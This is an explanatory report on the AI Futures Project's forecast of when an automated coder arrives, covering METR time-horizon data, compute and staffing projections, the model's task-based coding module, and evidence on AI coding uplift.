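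By early 2026 the lack of long tasks had become a practical problem. As METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's estimates of the 50% horizon had risen quickly in the preceding months:

| System | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
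| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the model had nearly saturated the suite, so few tasks were hard enough to show its limit. The human times for the longest tasks were also the most likely to be guesses. Cotra, who had joined METR since writing the biological anchors report, did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that an earlier forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 had been much too low.

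The AI Futures Project revised its parameters in April, when it switched to the 1.1 suite and added the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They gave three reasons: the trend was steeper under the new suite, the new systems had kept up the fast pace of 2024 and 2025, and the forecasters had looked more closely at the doubling times implied by the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the AC requirement from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

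In the illustration with *d* = 1, Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait from 6.2 years to 4.0. The faster doubling time accounts for about 20 months of the difference and the lower requirement for about six. The doubling time also had more data behind it than the requirement, which remained a judgement about how capable a system seemed.

A month later METR's suite could no longer measure the best systems reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR didn't distinguish between the 50% and 80% horizons in that warning. Sixteen hours is less than a hundredth of even Kokotajlo's reduced requirement. In August METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as having no published horizon.

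METR published results from a new set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measuring these capabilities was getting harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. That weakness matters less for the AC, which has to write code, than for the research taste that AI acquires later in the model.

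## The compute and staffing projections fed into the model

The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. The date when the leading company reaches that level depends partly on projections of the company's stock of computing power and the size of its human research and coding staff. The project supplies both projections in advance, and nothing that happens during a run changes them.

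### Growth rates and the expected slowdown

The group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, from AI 2027, projected that the leading company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. That rate is the product of projected 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips and 1.5-fold annual growth in the leading company's share of it.

The AI Futures Project lowered its compute and staff projections for the December model, and it estimates that this accounts for about a year of the delay in its forecast coding date. Kwa's note for METR approximates the new compute projection after 2030 as growth that falls linearly from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. Up to 2029, Kwa's simpler model has compute growing 2.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. It also assumes that staff doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year after that, but this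 staffing projection is Kwa's own rather than one from the AI Futures Model.

The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow because of limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting.

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the company uses a larger share of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only a little faster than the world's.

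By then the industry would also struggle to pay for faster growth. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers have no more spare chips to take over, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that investors who are unsure of their returns will build in steps and check the revenue before committing more. Each step will take longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build.

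Rapid growth in compute soon requires large amounts of power. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Tripling a year for two more years would bring it to about 17 gigawatts. In July 2026, the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Recruiting is simpler. A staff of 1,000 that doubled every year would pass a million after ten years.

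### How the company divides its compute

The model splits the company's compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. If the total grows 2.6-fold in a year, so does each part. Past growth gives the fixed split some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs grew at a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, although data on those runs are sparse after early 2025.

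A real company would move chips to wherever they were most useful. When a reader asked why the model didn't do this, Halstead replied that the team had given the question low priority because they expected it to affect the results less than other things. Modeling this might also have made the equations harder to solve. But Halstead's main difficulty was deciding what "optimal" should mean.

If the company wanted the most capable system it could have at the end of the year, its best plan would be to use all its compute for experiments at first and switch entirely to training at some later date. Experiments improve its methods, and better methods make every later hour of training more productive. Real companies don't work towards a single deadline, and adding a series of deadlines to the simulation seemed unnatural to Halstead.

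Another approach would be to work out the average amount of compute that training uses over a year:

average training compute = total compute × share in the main training system × fraction of the year spent on production training

For example, a company might have the equivalent of a million H100 chips, with 40% of them in its main training system. If that system spent three months of the year training a model for release, training would use an average of 100,000 H100s, or 10% of the total. The company would have to choose the system's size and the run's length together. The result would also depend on how good its methods were when the run began, which its earlier choices had determined. Halstead called this "a bit of a mess".

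An easier way to test the fixed split is to check whether moving one chip from running AI coders to experiments would change the speed of software progress. At the best possible split, it wouldn't. Halstead thought the team should plot this and bet that the model would fail. If it does, the fixed shares make the model's progress somewhat too slow, because a company that could adjust its split would do at least as well as one that couldn't.

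Another reader asked whether a company like Anthropic could double its research compute within a year if it wanted to. The model can't represent such a decision, but the direct effect of doubling would be modest. Doubling training compute would double effective compute once, which equals about three and a half months of growth at the recent rate of elevenfold a year. Doubling experiment compute would also speed up software research, but by less than a factor of two.

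Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If Anthropic keeps publishing these figures, they will show whether the shares stay roughly constant.

The December model also leaves out the time needed to apply a software improvement. In the model, effective compute rises as soon as the company finds a better method, but in practice the company has to train a new system before it benefits. The AI Futures Project added a simulation of the training run in August 2026, and the modeled takeoff became somewhat slower.

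### How slower compute growth delays the automated coder

The model multiplies the yearly growth factors of training compute and software efficiency to get the growth factor of effective compute, so a slowdown in either delays the AC.

In the earlier illustration, a three-year time horizon required about 4,000 times the effective compute of late 2025 if each doubling of the horizon was 10% easier than the last, and about 2.9 million times if every doubling was equally hard. The table shows how long each increase would take at different rates of compute growth, starting with the recent rate of 3.6-fold a year, assuming software efficiency triples every year.

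| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 4,000-fold | Time to grow 2.9-million-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold | 10.8-fold | 3.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.6-fold | 7.8-fold | 4.0 years | 7.2 years |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 4.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.25-fold | 3.75-fold | 6.3 years | 11.3 years |
| None | 3-fold | 7.5 years | 13.5 years |

Even if compute stops growing, software progress eventually reaches either target, but this takes more than twice as long as it does when compute grows at its recent pace.

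The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. On Kwa's path, growth is 2.6-fold through 2029, then drops to twofold and gradually declines. The company reaches the lower target around the start of 2030, before the slowdown has much effect. It reaches the higher target in late 2033, about half a year later than if 2.6-fold growth had continued.

These figures understate the delay, because experiments need chips too. When compute grows more slowly, the company can't expand its experiments as fast, and software progress slows as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes an extreme version of this, in which research compute is the only input to software progress. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is the compute used for research, then

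dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, then,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

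Halving the growth rate of research compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of software efficiency. (These are continuous growth rates, so half of 3.6-fold a year is about 1.9-fold.) The 4,000-fold increase would take 4.8 years instead of 3.5 if only compute growth halved, and seven years if software growth halved too.

The AI Futures Model should fall between these two cases. Research in the model depends on people and AI coders as well as chips, so slower compute growth holds back software progress less than the equation implies. The equation also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because extra labour has no effect in it.

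### What the inputs leave out

The simulation has no separate input for data. Lifland guesses that adding one would make the dates a bit later, but this applies mainly if AI-generated data can't fully replace data from people. Data could also turn out to be less of a bottleneck than the model assumes.

The model leaves out any feedback from AI to chip production and the wider economy, which makes its dates too late. Building factories takes longer than improving software, so the omission probably affects the AC date less than it affects how soon superintelligence follows. Lifland thinks a year might be enough for hardware and economic automation to make a substantial difference.

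*GATE* includes the effect of AI progress on chip supply, but this effect takes time because expanding chip production quickly is costly. In the AI Futures Model, a run where superintelligence takes 15 years to arrive has the same chip supply as one where AI never improves, which is hard to believe.

Halstead made a rough correction for this in August 2026 by capping the time from AC to TED-AI, the model's version of AGI. Each run had an equal chance of getting a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. At least half of the adjusted runs therefore reached TED-AI within five years of AC. The caps are only a guess, but Halstead thought a proper model of hardware automation would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

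Governments could also restrict AI development, which would make the dates later. Before August, the authors hadn't been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for this, and some explicitly assumed there would be no restrictions. They then agreed that all their forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible.

### Compute growth measured in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates, which it calls tentative, suggest that compute grew faster in 2025 than the AI Futures Project had projected in April of that year. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold, from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, compared with a projected 3.4-fold increase. The world's total stock of compute tripled, compared with a projected 2.25-fold increase.

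OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts of data centre capacity implied another year of roughly fourfold compute growth for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

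Growth in spending is an imperfect measure of growth in compute. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling spending in a year would normally buy nearly four times as much compute. But the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so the same money may have bought less compute than usual.

There were also signs of the limits the authors expected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If this continues, the world's total stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. That is slower than in Epoch AI's example of two companies running out of spare chips, so they would run out sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.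 If their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by around 2029 or 2030. Projecting a slowdown by about 2030 therefore still looks reasonable, even if growth before then is faster than the authors projected.

The evidence on whether financing will limit compute growth is mixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on their reserves. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right if financing becomes a problem only after several more years of growth.

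In August 2026 Halstead called the model's input series "somewhat rough" and said the team hadn't updated them since December, although his own expectations for investment in AI had risen. He also mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning unused room for gains from pretraining, the first phase of training on large amounts of data. The series didn't account precisely for this overhang, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

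Updating the series would probably move the AC date by months, not years. If the company's compute grew fourfold a year in 2026 and 2027 instead of 2.6-fold, it would have about 2.4 times as much by the end. With software efficiency growing threefold a year, that is equivalent to about five months of progress. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so the slowdown after 2030 had also become less important to their forecasts.

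## How the model represents the automation of coding

The compute and staffing projections feed into the model's coding module, which combines the company's human and AI coders into a single quantity of coding labour. The coding uplift is that quantity divided by what the human coders would produce alone.

### Coding as a range of tasks

The module treats coding as a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1 in the order in which AI becomes able to do them. The share *f* that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

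f = a / (1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln E₀)))

*E* is effective compute, E₀ is the midpoint of the curve, *v* sets its steepness, and *a* is its ceiling. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so a ceiling of 100% would always leave some coding that only people could do. The AI Futures Project considers this unrealistic and sets the default ceiling at 105%, so the curve passes 100% at a definite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary" in METR's note on the simpler model.

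Being able to do a task isn't the same as doing it cheaply. When AI first becomes able to do task *i*, at effective compute Eᵢ, each unit of compute replaces a modest amount of human labour. That amount, ηᵢ, then grows as a power of effective compute:

ηᵢ = η₀ × (E / Eᵢ)^s

At any given date, AI is therefore most efficient at the tasks it has been able to do the longest.

The work done on a task, Gᵢ, is the human labour on it plus ηᵢ times the AI compute on it, so people and AI are interchangeable within a task. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same structure, with capital and labour in place of AI and people, to model automation in the American economy. The module spreads the available people and compute across the tasks to produce the most coding labour.

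### Why the slowest task dominates

The tasks combine through a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, a standard tool in economics for cases where one input can partly make up for a lack of another:

L = (∫₀¹ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

*L* is total coding labour. The exponent ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If ρ were 1, *L* would be the plain average of the work on all tasks. As ρ becomes very negative, *L* comes to depend only on the task with the least work. The default is −2, which allows a little substitution.

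With just two tasks of equal weight, the formula becomes

L = ((G₁⁻² + G₂⁻²) / 2)^(−1/2)

Let the work on each task before AI equal 1.

| Work on task 1 | Work on task 2 | Coding labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.83 |

Doubling the work on both tasks has a larger effect than multiplying the work on one of them by 100. Raising 100 to the power −2 gives 0.0001, which adds almost nothing to the sum, so the result depends almost entirely on the slow task. In the last row, the people who used to do task 1 move to task 2. Most of the benefit of automating a task comes from freeing people to do the tasks that AI can't.

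The same reasoning gives a rough formula for uplift. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks at negligible cost, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. Putting this into the CES formula with ρ = −2 gives

uplift = (1 − f)^(−1.5)

Kwa's simpler model allows no substitution between tasks, so its uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks AI can do. Kwa describes the substitution in the AI Futures Model as very weak, but it raises uplift substantially once AI can do most of the tasks. When AI can do half the tasks, uplift is 2.8 with ρ = −2 and 2 with no substitution. When AI can do 90% of them, uplift is 32 with ρ = −2 and 10 with no substitution.

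Halstead defends the task-based formula as a standard, though "not necessarily good", way to model automation. He thinks a model of how engineers delegate work to agents and review the results would be more accurate, but the team didn't finish one in time for the launch.

### Parallel and serial labour

*L* is a measure of parallel labour. Doubling it is like hiring as many coders again, which helps less than making the existing coders twice as fast. More people have to coordinate, and some steps can't start until others finish. The model converts parallel labour into serial labour, the equivalent in speed, by raising it to a power of about 0.5:

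serial coding labour = L^0.5

A hundredfold increase in coding labour therefore counts as a tenfold increase. In the model's median case, the uplift is 32-fold when the automated coder (AC) arrives, which counts as less than sixfold.

The model uses the same exponent for people and AI coders. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than many new employees would, and the AI Futures Project agrees that AI labour should ideally have its own exponent.

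In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a test for distinguishing parallel uplift from serial uplift. A company has a parallel uplift of 4 if it would be indifferent between its AI tools and having four times as many employees without AI. It has a serial uplift of 4 if it would be indifferent between its AI tools and having its employees work four times as fast without AI.

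### Fitting the curve to the present

Three facts calibrate the module. The first is today's coding uplift, which determines how much of the coding AI can already do. The second is the spread of task difficulty, which determines whether automation comes nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of tasks that AI still can't do. The third is the level of effective compute at which an AI meets the definition of an AC.

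The December 2025 model used the time-horizon trend to set the AC level. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a version that doesn't specify this level. Instead, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing today, and the module calculates where the curve reaches full automation.

That makes the assumed shape of the curve more important. Suppose uplift is 2 today and AI does its share of the tasks using negligible resources. Lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101%, with the same uplift and growth rate, increases the distance to full automation by about 40%, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The December model fixed the AC level separately, so the ceiling couldn't affect it.

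The August update also corrected the December model's approximation that current progress was as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, this approximation understated how quickly effective compute was growing, and therefore how much effective compute each gain in time horizon required. This made the model's AC dates too early.

### Extrapolating uplift

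In December, Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that uplift would have been a much better trend to extrapolate than the time horizon if there had been a high-quality study of it every six months. By August there was still no such series of studies, but there was enough evidence for a rough estimate.

The AI Futures Project introduced the new method with a simple three-parameter version, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 removes the work people would do anyway and leaves AI's contribution. The module gives roughly this pattern in its early stages, because (1 − f)^(−1.5) is close to 1 + 1.5f when *f* is small, and the lower part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential.

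Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. In the full model the doubling time shortens as AC approaches, because the curve's ceiling is above 100%. The full model also allows for changes in the growth of compute and staff.

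The 2, its doubling time and the required 20 must all use the same unit. The module calculates uplift from parallel labour, while a speedup measured on individual tasks is closer to a serial one. If the 2 and its doubling time were serial but the 20 were parallel, the 20 would equal only about 4.5 in serial terms, and the wait would fall from 21 months to nine.

### METR's developer studies

The best-controlled evidence comes from two experiments by METR. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

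In August 2025 METR began a second study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (an uplift of about 1.2) and by 4% for the new ones (about 1.04). Both confidence intervals were wide enough to include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

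Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Also, the participants were open-source developers, while the model uses the uplift at a leading AI company.

### Surveys of staff

Anthropic has asked its own employees how much its models raise their productivity. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 document on that model's abilities and risks, seven researchers each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Six estimated their gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, an uplift of 1.25. In a similar survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, the mean uplift was about 2.5, with answers from 1.3 to 8. In April 2026 Anthropic put the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview at around 4.

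Kokotajlo uses these surveys mainly for the growth rate. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capability. Adjusting for this, Kokotajlo got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

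The surveys differ in ways that affect this calculation. The 1.25 is the median of six answers from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is the geometric mean from a Slack poll of 130 people, according to METR (2026). The six earlier answers have a geometric mean of 1.35, and using that instead of 1.25 would lengthen Kokotajlo's adjusted doubling time to about four months.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. If they exaggerate it by a constant amount, the true gain grew faster than the reported gain, and its starting point is very uncertain. The developers in METR's first study overestimated by about 40 percentage points, which is more than the 25% gain reported in the first Anthropic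 survey.

Greenblatt also doubts the figure of 4. Anthropic didn't publish the question, so it is unclear what employees thought they were estimating. He guessed that the serial uplift was about 1.55 for all work at Anthropic and 1.75 for research engineering. He said that if a serial uplift of 4 were real, his median wait for AC would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. Kokotajlo's simple method gives a similar wait, 13 months, if today's uplift is 4.

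METR ran a larger survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the value.

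The respondents' median estimates of their uplift were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The rise from 1.3 to 2 implies a doubling time of about seven months for uplift minus 1, not far from Kokotajlo's five. The forecast rise to 2.5 implies a doubling time of about 20 months. With Kokotajlo's doubling time, uplift would reach 6.3 by March 2027, so either he or the median respondent must be far off.

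### Estimates from published code

Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rather than relying on self-reports. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

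The starting figure is based on only two of 101 days, and the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025. Nearly all the growth came in 2026. The three models ranked the changes in much the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate of its size was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. METR (2026) gives the same caveat for its own estimates of time savings, which come from records of people working with coding agents.

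The evidence is consistent with a wide range of values for today's uplift and a moderately wide range for its growth. In the table, only one of Kokotajlo's three numbers changes at a time.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Wait | AC date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
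| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Even the most extreme of these changes moves the date by only two years, while the disputed shape of the time-horizon trend can move it by two decades.

### How much the extra code is worth

AI makes some code so easy to produce that people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Greenblatt thought that AI was already writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code had low value. The coding module has a fixed set of tasks, which doesn't include these new, less useful ones. If a forecaster enters an uplift that counts them, the model will overstate how close AI is to replacing the staff.

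METR (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a code change. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of the work is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen by a factor of 1.41. As long as people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the other two figures:

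uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The gap widens as AI gets better. If AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the three figures are 1.67, 2.24 and 3. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Asking people in a survey how long last week's work would have taken without AI measures the uplift on new tasks, including all the Cadillac tasks.

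Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated the uplift on coding that this would imply if the new code were as good as the old. The uplift would be 8 if engineers still spend the same share of their time coding, but it could be as low as about 5 if they have moved most of their time into coding, or as high as 23 if they have moved most of it elsewhere. All of these are well above Kokotajlo's 2, and an uplift of 8 would leave only about seven months until AC on his other assumptions.

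Kwa then discounts the figure because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and the two are poor substitutes. Under Kwa's assumptions about that difference, the value of the code has risen five- to sevenfold. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data came from ten people and older AI systems. Adjusting for this as well leaves a gain of roughly 3.4 to 4.3 times, close to the disputed figure of 4 from Anthropic's survey.

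Getting down to 2 also requires discounting code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, but nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's output it makes up. Kwa doubts that it outweighs the rest of the increase, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is therefore lower than the volume of code would suggest, but higher than the experiments would.

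### Revenue and the weighting of the methods

The August version can also use revenue to estimate when AC will be achieved. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The model assumes that ECI rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved AC, and the model finds the corresponding ECI score.

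This improves on extrapolating revenue by date, as the AI Futures Project did in December, because slower data centre construction now slows revenue growth too, and AI-driven research speeds it up. But revenue also depends on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each sale. The AI Futures Project expected such factors to slow growth, so its median estimates of current growth were five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The revenue needed for AC is a guess as well. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date of AC by about 15 months.

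The AI Futures Project runs the model separately with each method and combines the results using weights that each author chooses. Uplift gets the most weight because the authors have a clearer idea of its value at AC, and because its growth should stay closer to exponential as effective compute rises. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

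All three methods gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters before seeing what dates they produced. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The methods also share projections of compute and staff, so an error in those would shift all three dates together.

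## How faster coding becomes faster AI progress

The model puts coding labour through two more equations. The first calculates how fast the company can run experiments, and the second calculates how fast those experiments improve its software. A coding speedup shrinks at both steps, because experiments also need chips and ideas get harder to find.

### From code to experiments

Experiment throughput, written *X*, depends on both coding labour and compute:

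X = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

*L* is serial coding labour, which grows as the square root of coding uplift if the human staff stays the same. *C* is experiment compute, raised to the power 0.65 to account for diminishing returns, so doubling the raw compute multiplies *C* by about 1.6. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to coding, and *r* sets how well labour or compute can make up for a shortage of the other.

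The model combines coding labour and compute using the CES formula again, but with *r* at about −0.155 instead of the coding module's −2. So coding labour can replace compute more easily than work on one coding task can replace work on another. For example, coders can save compute by finding a bug before an experiment runs. But because *r* is negative, coding labour can never replace compute completely.

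Suppose *C* and *L* both start at 1, and *a* is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration. If *L* rises to 4, then

4^(−0.155) = 0.807

X = (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.807)^(−6.45) = 1.47

Four times as much serial labour raises throughput by about half. If *L* grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains:

X = 0.7^(−6.45) ≈ 10

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of coding uplift.

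| Coding uplift | Serial coding labour | Experiment throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.47 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 7.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 |

In this example, an uplift of 32, the model's median when the automated coder (AC) arrives, raises throughput by only 60%. Throughput then approaches its ceiling so slowly that it is still more than a quarter below the ceiling with a million times as much serial labour.

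Nobody can observe what unlimited coding labour would do, so the team had to guess the ceiling. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. The width of this range matters less while AI is still taking over the coding. With *r* fixed and *L* at 4, a ceiling of 2 gives a throughput of 1.14, and a ceiling of 201 gives 2.1. The two throughputs differ a hundredfold only when labour is nearly unlimited.

### Why a permanent speedup fades

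The model defines research effort as experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, which is the value a company gets from each experiment. Better taste therefore still increases research effort even when adding more coding labour barely increases throughput.

Effort then raises software efficiency, *S*:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × effort

The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. It has the same form as the earlier equation for a compute slowdown, with research effort in place of research compute. β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate of software efficiency is

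growth rate of S = effort / S^β

Constant effort would produce constant growth if β were 0, but it produces less and less growth as software improves if β is above 0. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that diminishing growth has been the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research.

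A permanent speedup therefore has only a temporary effect on the growth rate. To see this, multiply both sides of the original equation by βS^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of S^β, and the powers of *S* on the right cancel:

d(S^β)/dt = β × effort

S^β is a running total of research effort. If effort doubles permanently, every later addition to the total is twice as large. The part from before the doubling eventually becomes negligible, so the total is about twice what it would have been. Software efficiency, S, therefore approaches 2^(1/β) times what it would have been but doesn't exceed it.

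The growth rate doubles at first and then falls back. If effort had been growing at a steady rate *n*, and software at the steady rate this supports, then at a time *t* after the doubling the growth rate is

2 / (2 − e^(−nt))

times its old value. Take a β of 0.5 and software efficiency that had been tripling every year. Growth is twice its old rate on the first day, 1.41 times after one year, 1.2 times after two, and 1.03 times after five. The final gain is fourfold, or about 15 months of ordinary progress.

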